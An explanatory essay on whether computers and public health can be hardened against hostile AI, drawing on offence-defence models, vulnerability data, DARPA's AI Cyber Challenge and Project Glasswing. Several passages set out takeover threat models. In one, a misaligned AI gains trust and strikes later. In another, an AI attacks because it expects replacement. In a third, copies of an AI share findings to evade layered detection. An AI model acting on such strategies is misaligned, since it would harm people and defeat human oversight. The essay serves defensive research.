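# Can computers and biology be hardened against hostile AI?

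## The claim that defences can be built against hostile AI

Most AI safety work tries to train AI systems to pursue what people want (alignment) or to keep them under control. Another line of work tries to protect the things an AI might attack. Its proponents hold that people can make computers, networks and public health so hard to attack that a hostile AI, or a person using one, could not do decisive harm. "Hostile AI" here means an AI system that acts against people, whether at someone's direction or because of its own goals. A misaligned AI, called "unfriendly AI" in older writing, is one whose own goals conflict with what people want. Hardening a system means changing it in advance so that attacks on it fail or do little damage.

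The idea began among technologists and has since reached official documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats "societal resilience", the ability of societies to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, as part of defence in depth (several defences, all of which an attacker must get through). Its examples include checks on orders for custom-made DNA and response plans for cyberattacks. The report also judges current efforts uneven and largely untested. In July 2026, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a list of research priorities, made societal resilience a main heading alongside risk assessment, trustworthy development and control.

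The argument's first premise is that someone will eventually build or release a hostile AI, so safety should not depend on every AI being friendly. Its second premise is that some defences do not weaken as the attacker gets smarter, so they are worth building even against an opponent more intelligent than any human.

### Terms from computer security and public health

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do something its owner does not allow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relays an everyday example in MIRI's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). Companies sent customers automatic mail from an invented address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. A man registered the domain and began to receive the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements.

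A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows about but the defender does not, like a way to open a common lock that burglars have found before its manufacturer. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Phone updates often contain patches, and an owner who keeps postponing them remains vulnerable to attacks that are public knowledge by then.

The attack surface is all the points at which someone can attack a system. One reader of Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, noticed that its web page tried to load content from eight outside domains. Each domain adds to the attack surface because a break-in there could reach the reader's browser. The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a system to be secure. For a banking app, it includes the phone's processor and operating system, and a flaw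 in either can expose the account no matter how carefully the bank wrote the app.

Public health measures can end an outbreak without preventing every infection. They need to keep the reproduction number, R, below 1, where R is the average number of people each infected person infects. If everyone with flu passes it to two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If 100 people have flu and R is 0.8, the tenth round produces about 11 new cases, and the outbreak dies out. Computer security often has no such target, because leaving even one server unpatched can be enough to lose everything on it.

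### Defences that do not depend on the attacker's intelligence

A security professional in MIRI's dialogue uses a calculation to explain why intelligent attackers are much more dangerous than accidents. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10 to the power 2,400 possible inputs. Suppose 10 to the power 100 of them make the program misbehave. Random inputs, arriving at a billion per second, would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program can search for one and may well find it.

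A more intelligent attacker is better at searching for flaws, but the search can succeed only if the system has some. The professional says that if "your system literally has no misbehavior modes at all", it does not matter that the attacker has an IQ of 160 and the defender 140.

Password storage is a small working example of such a defence. A website could encrypt its password file and hide the key, then encrypt that key and hide the second one. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check a login against but cannot turn back into the password. An attacker who steals the file has nothing that the login page will accept. The dialogue lists three remaining weaknesses: a user may choose "password" as a password, an attacker may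 read the password from memory just after the user types it, and the hash may be breakable.

Formal verification takes the same approach furthest, using a machine-checked proof that a program meets an exact written specification of what it must and must not do. The essay *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* recommends it against superintelligent systems because a proof can rule out a kind of behaviour without anyone having to foresee the attacks that might lead to it. The proof protects only against behaviour that the specification rules out.

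In 2017, a reader commenting on the sequel on the forum LessWrong asked why nobody treated the line about misbehaviour modes as a serious plan. The reader argued that if people cannot secure the internet against nation states, they have little hope against an AI in the wrong hands. The reader also argued that a friendly AI will not stay friendly, because hostile people will copy and alter it. In the reader's view, someone with a security mindset avoids assumptions that may fail, including the assumption that nobody will connect a hostile AI to the internet, since neither secrecy nor international cooperation is likely to hold. The reader wanted critical systems simple enough for people to prove them secure. The reader granted that this was a long way off, but considered it a more plausible research project than making sure nobody in the world builds an unfriendly AI.

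A defender of MIRI's position agreed with much of this, including the expectation that someone would connect a hostile AI to the internet, but asked how the world could reach good long-term outcomes without alignment. The defender argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across intellectual tasks, spreads through independent discovery at least as much as through leaks and espionage. Solving only one part of that problem would therefore do little good. The first reader answered that the proofs were meant for services exposed to the internet, so that a hostile agent would find no bugs to exploit there. Another participant denied that an AI has a "friendly part" that an attacker could strip out, arguing that friendliness lies deep in the architecture, as security does in an operating system. The first reader replied that people who had learned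 to build a friendly AI could still build an unfriendly one by accident.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Servers without bugs would close one route to power for a hostile AI, regardless of who built it or why. They would not affect what very capable AIs do by permitted means, such as trading, persuading, or running institutions that people have handed over to them. The demand for alignment is compelling for these activities, and the reader's argument does not answer it. The reader did establish that hardening is worth having whether or not alignment succeeds.

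### From cyber attack to AGI, and from shields to d/acc

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann published a fuller version the same year in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written for the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit. They observe that today's cyber attacks are a small subset of what an AGI could do, so a world safe against AGI would also be safe against cyber attack. Similarly, they argue that a world safe against advanced nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, would also be safe against biological attack.

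They then explain why security has to come first. Even if the first AGI sits in an impenetrable box, knowledge of how to build one will spread, and somebody will release one. A released AGI will often be able to find vulnerabilities and invent ways to attack them. Only the enforcement mechanisms of the other systems it deals with can hold it to agreed rules, and those mechanisms are no more trustworthy than the computers they run on. Security against cyber attack is therefore necessary for safety against AGI, but not sufficient.

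Peterson and colleagues go further, arguing that to the degree that a system is formally secure, its security does not depend on the attacker's intelligence, so people can cross the threshold before AGI arrives and stay across it afterwards. They think most of the necessary techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s, and they blame the delay on the cost of replacing software that a multi-trillion-dollar industry already relies on. They also warned that, before AGI, attack software would find new zero-days while in contact with its target instead of relying on a stockpile. That warning looks sound now that AI models can find previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

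They concede two gaps. A proof about software assumes that the hardware matches its design, so a trap door built into a chip defeats every such proof. A superintelligence might also persuade people to give it what it wants. They could not exclude this but thought it implausible that people would be so gullible. This is one of the paper's weaker judgements, given how often ordinary fraudsters persuade people to reveal their passwords.

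The proposed defence against physical threats comes from K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation*. Drexler proposed an "active shield", a network of defensive systems, installed widely in advance, that detects attacks and reacts to them. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a later book chapter from the Foresight Institute, likens such machines to white blood cells. Under this plan, attacks should fail even where nobody can stop people from attempting them.

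An active shield is more like a police force than a lock, and it has similar problems to a police force. To catch a biological attack in preparation, it would have to monitor small-scale work in small laboratories that use general-purpose equipment. The Foresight Institute chapter says readers should be "aghast" at that much surveillance. It proposes encrypting the sensor data and having many shields monitor one another, so that the others can overpower any that goes rogue. Peterson and colleagues also warn that whoever is about to deploy a shield first might use the advantage to strike, which gives rivals who fear this a reason to strike earlier, and they see no simple answer to this problem.

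Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, restated the general idea in an essay of late 2023 and named it d/acc. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, says the name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that people should speed up technology, but favour technologies that protect over those that harm, and those that distribute power over those that concentrate it. The resulting tools should keep people safe without assuming that good people, or good AIs, are in charge. He links the two preferences by arguing that where attack is easy, people tend to end up either fighting or ruled by the strongest, so free societies need defence to be easy. Many of his examples, such as air filters, open-source vaccines and cryptography, protect people without policing them, so they avoid much of the trouble with shields.

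Buterin also argued that holding AI back will not be enough. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that even a laptop will eventually be able to run a superintelligence, so any delay to frontier AI only gives people more time, and what matters is how they use it.

### Who attacks, and what counts as success

Much of this writing doesn't distinguish the threat of people using AI to attack from the threat of an AI acting on its own. The 2026 international report does. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it places cyberattacks and biological risks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

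What a defence can do can depend on whether the attacker is a human or a misaligned AI. Human attackers usually want to live, can fear arrest or retaliation, and may depend on a company that can cut off their access to its AI. A misaligned AI may have none of these restraints, and it cannot catch the disease it spreads. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a forum essay, describes two routes such an AI might take. It could carry out a rapid "blitz" on existing vulnerabilities, or it could let people gradually integrate it into their systems and strike later. Hardening works directly against the blitz. It does much less against an AI whose users have given it passwords and permissions, because that AI needs no vulnerability to get in. An air filter removes the same share of a virus whether a human or an AI released it.

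People who say that a defence "works" may also mean different results. The strictest standard is that an attack does no harm at all, which suits small, critical components. The professional in MIRI's dialogue applies this standard when she asks for a main line of defence that holds, with any weaker defences as a fallback.

A looser standard is that society survives the harm. Buterin illustrates it with a story set in 2042. A virus that might once have been five times worse than Covid reaches a city where filters already clean most indoor air. About 60% of people wear masks when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive, which is enough to push R below 1. Some people fall ill, and the outbreak is over two months later. Peterson and colleagues similarly aim to avoid the worst cases and treat everything else as minor by comparison.

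A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* who had worked in fraud prevention observed that banks accept some fraud losses each year because stopping them would cost more. Losses a hundred times larger would ruin the banks, but the commenter thought that unlikely. Hostile AI puts that assumption in doubt, so the fact that banks have tolerated losses to human criminals is poor evidence that future losses will stay tolerable.

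The least demanding standard is that defences make an attacker doubt success enough not to try. An AI that expects people to shut it down after a failed attack may be deterred if it thinks failure is fairly likely, even if it thinks success is more likely. This standard relies more than any other on the attacker fearing the consequences of failure. It fails against someone who does not care about surviving, and against an AI that expects people to replace it soon anyway and so has little to lose by attacking.

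### The steps an attack must complete

All three standards can draw on the fact that a large attack has to succeed at several steps in a row. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protective measures by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy its effects. The table makes a similar division for attacks on computers and on public health.

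| Step | On computers | What cuts it | On public health | What cuts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the means | Find a vulnerability | Repairing flaws first; safe programming languages; proof | Obtain a dangerous pathogen | Control of biological materials; checks on DNA orders and the people placing them |
| Reach the target | Connect to an exposed system | A smaller attack surface; trustworthy hardware | Expose the first people | Clean indoor air |
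| Spread | Move from one machine to the next | Isolation between components | Keep R above 1 | Early detection; masks; clean indoor air |
| Do lasting damage | Destroy data or halt services | Backups; manual fallbacks | Cause severe illness and death | Vaccines; treatments |

If an attack requires four independent steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of succeeding at each, the whole attack succeeds about 41% of the time. A defence that halves the chance of success at any one step also halves the chance for the whole attack, so several mediocre defences can together provide good protection.

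Defences are often not independent of each other. The professional in MIRI's dialogue gives the example of a file protected by seven keys hidden in seven places on one disk. An attacker who has obtained the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly, so the other five add almost no protection. The computer defences in the table can have the same weakness, because the isolation between components and the login checks on each of them may all rely on one operating system, and a single flaw in it can disable them together.

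## How attack and defence costs compare as both sides grow stronger

Attackers and defenders can both use better AI, so the value of hardening depends on who gains when both sides improve. The usual measure is the offence-defence balance, a concept from the study of war that compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with what the defender spends. If a state has to invest $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has invested $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

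In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argues that a balance between attack and defence exists only for a specific operation with a specific goal between specific adversaries, not for computing as a whole. She therefore disputes many policymakers' assumption that computing favours attackers. Her measure of the balance includes what each side stands to gain, comparing the value of attacking minus its cost with the value of defending minus its cost.

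Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. Breaking into computers can be cheap, but damaging the centrifuges required detailed knowledge of how Iran controlled the pressure inside them. Engineers mostly carry such knowledge in their heads, so the attackers needed human spies to get it. Slayton judges that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The balance would have been quite different if the goal had been to copy documents. Both sides also valued the outcome at far more than they spent, so an attacker may go ahead even when the attack costs it far more than it costs the defender.

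### A model of the search for zero-days

A fixed ratio also implies that if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) reject this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* with the example of a wall. A wall along half a border does little good, because the attacker goes around it. Doubling the budget completes the wall and much more than doubles the protection. So the balance can shift merely because both sides spend more.

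They apply the idea to zero-days. Suppose a system contains N vulnerabilities, and one unit of effort finds one of them on average. An attacker who makes effort A finds A of them, or all N if A is larger than N. A defender who makes effort D finds and removes D of them, again up to N. If the two searches are unrelated, the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is (N − D)/N. The expected number of zero-days, E[S], is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by that chance:

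E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table works this out for a system with ten flaws.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes the same effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides make little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. More effort on both sides then gives the attacker more zero-days, an effect Garfinkel and Dafoe call "gap exploitation". But the number of flaws is finite, and eventually the defender has already removed nearly every flaw the attacker finds, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call "saturation". At full saturation the attacker gets nothing, however great its effort. This makes precise the earlier claim that a smarter attacker gains nothing from a system without flaws.

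Saturation is hard to reach in a large system. If a system has 1,000 flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker has on average 250 zero-days when each side has found half the flaws, and still has about ten when each has found 99%. The average drops below one only when the defender has found 999. Finding most of the flaws is therefore not enough if a single one can let an attacker in. Small, simple systems are easier to protect because the defender has fewer flaws to find before the attacker is likely to have none left.

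Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same rise and fall in the attacker's advantage in a model of ground invasions, but not in one of missile defence. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target. On average, 10 missiles get through if the attacker fires 100, and 100 get through if it fires 1,000. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker unless the ship can fill the sky with interceptors, and that many would probably get in each other's way. High spending on both sides favours the defender only where it can cover every point of attack.

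### Whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws

The model assumes that one side's discoveries reveal nothing about the other's. An older argument against looking for flaws at all rests on much the same assumption. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compares what happens when a well-meaning researcher reports a flaw and when the researcher keeps quiet. Reporting it causes some break-ins, because attackers read the announcement and go after machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Call the cost of these break-ins Cpub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability p. In that case the public suffers a period of secret attacks, costing Cpriv, and then Cpub as well once the flaw becomes known. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if

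p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

If secret and public attacks do equal harm, the chance of rediscovery has to be above one half. Rescorla thought it was usually far lower, because different researchers look at different parts of a program. A correspondent objected that, in his long experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study.

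The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, later studied a collection of secret zero-days from 2002 to 2016. CyberScoop reports that other people had rediscovered 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average. According to The Intercept (2017), a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or more, and severe flaws did not disappear any sooner than minor ones. The rediscovery rates count only flaws that someone else both found and disclosed, according to slides by the study's lead author (Ablon, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*). They therefore omit cases where attackers found the same flaw and kept it secret.

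RAND's figures support Rescorla, because rediscovery had not reached the one-half threshold even after 14 years. The figures also suggest that human defenders were near the bottom of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. If defenders independently find only about 6% of an attacker's flaws in a year, doubling the effort of both sides gives the attacker almost twice as many zero-days.

AI seems to be changing the rediscovery rate. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, cheap AI models on 95 flaws that the security company AISLE had found with its AI system in eight open-source projects. The models received the files containing the flaws but were not told what was wrong. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four passes. When the models also received a short AI-written security briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. If the models had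 succeeded independently at their individual rates, all ten would have been expected to find about 0.2 flaws in common and miss about 0.03, so their discoveries were strongly correlated.

The test exaggerates how often this would happen. Choosing the right files is a large part of the work, and the designated files had a median of only 911 lines. An AI had also already found each of the flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three models looked for six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. Still, the human correspondent's experience now looks like a better guide than Rescorla's assumption, at least for flaws that common AI tools can find.

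Garfinkel and Dafoe anticipated that attackers' and defenders' automated tools might find the same flaws, and calculated that this would favour the defender. In the system with ten flaws, if each side independently finds five, the attacker is left with 2.5 zero-days on average. If the defender has an 80% chance of also finding each flaw the attacker finds, that average falls to one. This overlap also reverses Rescorla's argument, because a flaw that others will soon find is worth reporting and repairing.

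The defender gets this benefit only by searching at least as well as the attacker. AISLE's system had found the 11 flaws that all the cheap models missed, so a defender who relied on those models would have stayed exposed to anyone with a better one. Nine of the 11 were in programs written in C, the language of basic internet software such as OpenSSL, which encrypts connections. Even a defender with the same model as the attacker has to use it thoroughly, since a single pass by one of the cheap models found on average only 68% of the flaws it found in four passes.

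### Whether flaws run out, and whether repairs keep up

Saturation also requires defenders to remove flaws faster than programmers add them. If a system has 1,000 flaws, and defenders remove 900 in a year while new code adds another 900, the system still has 1,000.

Rescorla looked for signs that the supply of flaws was shrinking. He grouped 1,391 flaws from a public database by the year they entered the software. If searching used up the flaws, people should have found fewer each quarter as the software aged. Of the yearly groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. At the fastest rate he could get from the data, using a method he knew exaggerated the decline, the remaining flaws would have halved about every two and a half years. He could not rule out that there was no decline.

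The evidence from OpenBSD, an operating system that its developers audit heavily, is more hopeful. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* found that OpenBSD's flaws became scarcer, although a later analysis with more data found that the decline began later and was slower than he had first estimated. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still treats it as an open question whether this happens in software generally. It reports that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but this doesn't settle the question, because discoveries would surge at first whether the supply of flaws was about to run out or was practically endless.

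The model also rests on the false assumption that a flaw stops mattering as soon as the defender finds it. Someone still has to write a patch that works, and users have to install it. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. At that rate, a defender who found and patched all 1,000 flaws in a system would leave about 70 that an attacker could still use. Many organisations also take months to install patches.

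Delays in fixing flaws matter more when attackers and defenders find the same ones. A researcher who reports a vulnerability commonly gives the software's maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Lbath and colleagues point out that this assumes nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. With RAND's 90-day rediscovery rate of 0.87%, that assumption was reasonable. If attackers run the same AI tools as the researcher, it may become unreasonable, and the overlap in the flaws both sides find will hurt defenders who repair slowly, even though it helps those who repair quickly.

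### What several layers of defence can do

A defender who cannot find every flaw can make attackers get through several defences in a row. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how many layers of defence are needed to withstand a very large number of inventive AI attackers. Existing automated attacks are a poor guide because AI attackers could each try something different, whereas the copies of a computer worm all do the same thing and so usually all fail or all succeed against a given target.

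Let p be the chance that an attempt gets past one layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting past all n of them is p^n, and the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p^n)^N. The chance L that at least one succeeds is therefore

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

When L and p^n are both small, L is approximately N × p^n. The number of attempts that the defender can withstand at a chosen level of risk is then

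N ≈ L / p^n

Lohn's example uses weak layers, each of which fails 43% of the time, and accepts a 0.1% chance of any breach. Within that limit, ten layers can withstand about five attempts, twenty about 21,000, and thirty roughly 100 million. Each added layer multiplies the number of attempts the defence can withstand by 2.3, so the attacker must multiply attempts to match each layer the defender adds. This strongly favours the defender, provided that the layers really are independent. However, each layer may also slow people's work or annoy them.

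Some defences aim only to delay an intruder until someone notices. The calculation is much the same, except that p is now the chance of getting past a layer undetected. If AI speeds up attack and detection equally, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can make more attempts per week. A few more layers offset the extra attempts. Falling behind in relative speed is more serious. If detection becomes half as fast relative to the attack, the defender needs about twice as many layers to keep each attack's chance of success the same.

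The analysis so far assumes that attackers learn nothing from a failed attempt. Lohn also considers attackers who keep trying one layer until they break it, and for whom it then stays broken. If each try succeeds with probability p, such an attacker fails (1 − p)/p times per layer on average before getting through. With 15 layers and a 5% chance of success at each try, that makes 19 failures per layer and 285 in total. A patient attacker whom nobody detects will eventually get through any number of layers of this kind.

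Detection restores the defence. Let d be the chance that the defender notices any one attempt. When p and d are small, the chance that a single attacker gets through all n layers unnoticed is about e^(−nd/p). Multiplying by the number of attackers gives the approximate chance that at least one gets through, and keeping that small requires

nd/p − ln(number of attackers) > 1

preferably by a few points. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers, whose natural logarithm is about 11.5. With 15 layers and both p and d at 5%, nd/p is 15, which leaves a margin of 3.5. The exact formula gives a chance of breach just under 5%. Doubling the number of attackers roughly doubles that risk. Doubling the detection rate cuts it to about one in a hundred million.

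Lohn makes two important assumptions: that attackers do not tell each other what they have learned, because defenders might be listening, and that defenders who catch an intruder repair every layer the intruder had broken. Rival criminal gangs may well keep their findings to themselves. But thousands of copies of one AI working for one operator could share theirs privately, and then no single copy would have to fail 285 times without being caught. Only quick repairs after each detection would hinder them.

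### Flaws that several layers share

The exponential advantage disappears when layers share a weakness. Suppose every layer relies on a common component, such as an operating system, and there is a 1% chance that it has a fatal flaw the attacker will find. With ten of Lohn's weak layers and five attempts, the total risk of a breach is about 1.1%. With twenty layers it is 1.0%, and with a hundred it is still 1.0%. Past a certain point, money is better spent on improving the common component, or replacing it in some of the layers, than on adding another layer.

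The 1% figure is only an illustration, but shared components have failed badly in practice. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cites Log4j and Heartbleed, each a flaw in a single software library that large parts of the internet relied on. Programmers can also put the same weakness into unrelated products by copying a faulty example from a popular website. AI could make this worse if a few models write most of the world's code and repeat the same mistakes, or if many organisations rely on one model for defence and it misses the same attacks at all of them. Lohn suggests telling the models to vary their designs. That is easier than getting thousands of human programmers to do so, but it would not help where all the designs still run on the same processor.

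Differences between attackers can also make the layers less independent. Suppose one attempt in a hundred comes from an attacker who can beat each layer 80% of the time, while the rest come from attackers who beat each layer 43% of the time. An average attempt against twenty layers has about a 1 in 8,700 chance of success, compared with about 1 in 21 million if every attacker had the 43% rate. A system that has withstood many ordinary attackers may therefore be much less safe against an exceptional one than its record suggests.

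### Eighteen arguments and no overall winner

Lohn's 2025 review collects nine common arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. The arguments for defenders are that they decide how their systems are laid out, can prepare to recover from damage, can watch their own networks, can give them as much computing power as they can afford, and outnumber attackers. Attackers also have to get past every defence, need time, risk escalating the conflict and usually act illegally. The arguments for attackers are that they need only one success, choose whom to attack, when, and for what purpose, and can find targets easily. Defenders also have to keep services running, go through more bureaucracy, repeat the same mistakes in many programs and depend on shared components.

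Some of these arguments are compatible even though they sound contradictory. An attacker has to beat every layer in a single campaign, which is why p^n is small, but only one campaign has to succeed, which is why the number of campaigns, N, matters. Other arguments, such as those about escalation and the law, are weak if the attacker is a misaligned AI that does not fear retaliation.

AI could give expert help both to a small hospital defending its computers and to an unskilled criminal attacking them. Defenders can run large models on their own machines with full access to their data. An intruder has to run a small model on the victim's computer or send data out, and either may reveal the intrusion. But AI will not necessarily speed up the approvals a defender needs before shutting down a suspicious program, and organisations that replace manual controls with AI lose a fallback that hackers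 could not reach.

Lohn also imagines a superior defensive AI that has identified and blocked a million methods of attack, facing an inferior AI that knows only a thousand. The attacker succeeds if even one of its thousand is missing from the defender's million, but fails if the defender has found them all. Which outcome is more realistic depends on how correlated the two AIs' discoveries are, so the rediscovery tests are directly relevant.

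Lohn concludes, as Slayton does, that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence in computing overall. The models help to explain why. A small program that experts have audited for years may be close to saturation, while a company's sprawling network is far from it, so the same improvement in AI could make the program safer and the network less safe.

### Why a spreading pathogen does not fit these models

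Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, and neither their model nor Lohn's applies easily to them. In both models, the attacker must put effort into each discovery or attempt, but a contagious pathogen spreads without further effort from the attacker. After the first infections, the number of people exposed depends on how the population lives and protects itself, and hardly at all on the attacker's budget.

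Those attempts also tend to succeed or fail together, as identical copies of a computer worm do. A strain that evades a vaccine in one person will probably evade it in many others. A programmer who finds a flaw in software can fix the code, and everyone can install the corrected version, but learning how a virus enters human cells does not stop it from entering them.

In another respect the defender's task is easier, because public health only has to keep R below 1 and can do so with partial coverage that would fail in software. But if protection falls slightly short and R stays above 1, the outbreak keeps growing, so a small difference in defence spending can greatly change the harm. The layered model does apply before release, when an attacker still has to obtain materials and get past separate checks, as long as the checks don't all share the same gap.

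## Finding and repairing software flaws with AI

After a defender finds a flaw, someone has to confirm it, report it, write a patch, release the patch and install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster but has done far less for the work that follows.

### From discovery to installation

Claude Mythos Preview found one such flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificate that verifies a website's identity, making a fake bank page look genuine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several organisations with access to the model now find flaws more than ten times as fast as before. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

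Next, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real. wolfSSL is open-source software, so anyone can read its code, and volunteers maintain much such software. To spare them false alarms, Anthropic sends many of its findings to six outside security firms. A firm reproduces each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits its pace.

The maintainers then write a patch. If they finish before the usual 90-day deadline, the finder waits about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. In spring 2026, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. AI can draft a patch in minutes, but someone has to check that it removes the flaw and breaks nothing else.

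Maintainers also decide when to release the patch. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool built into thousands of products. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) says his team brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw.

Installation is often the slowest step. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, an official at ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, said in 2025 that patching a vulnerability took an average of 491 days in health care and 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Even owners who want to update their software may be unable to. IT staff at a large US power company found an outdated copy of curl's library on a Windows computer and asked Stenberg's team to update it. The team couldn't, because another application had installed the file and only that application's maker could safely replace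 it. Stenberg advised the company to first find out which application that was.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a two-year contest to see how much AI could do to find and repair software flaws without people. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest's design. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, modelling most of them on past vulnerabilities. Each team's system then ran for about 143 hours with no human help, on a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. A system scored points for an input that proved a flaw existed, and more points for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working. Late submissions earned fewer points, and inaccurate ones lowered its score.

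Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Some older accounts of the final give 77% and 61%, because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

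DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task. A task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking these together, so this figure is not the cost of repairing a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the teams' total spending as $359,000, which is about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. A single system would have cost less, since the seven teams largely duplicated each other's work.

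Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy to find. An ordinary fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes, found 34 of the 63 when Zhang and colleagues ran it under ideal conditions. The teams found 22 that the fuzzer had missed, mostly by using language models. Reliability mattered as much as skill. The systems that came second and third both stopped working partway through, and the winner gained most of its lead after that.

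AI was less reliable at fixing flaws than at finding them. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, a general coding tool, running a model from early 2025. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers judged 20 of them wrong. Some patches limited how many times a loop could run without fixing why it never ended. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. Among the finalists, the top two teams got 84% and 79% of their patches right, while two others got fewer than a third right. Newer models should do better, but automatic checks can still miss mistakes like these.

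The finalists later applied their systems to widely used software for a bonus prize. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It had decided against releasing its Mythos Preview model to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead, Anthropic gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

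Mythos Preview had already found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, the heavily audited system that Ozment studied. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in them. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those the model rated serious, and confirmed 91% as real and 62% as serious.

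Repairs were far behind discoveries. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had patches. Anthropic gave three reasons: most of the reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code had moved much faster, using a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

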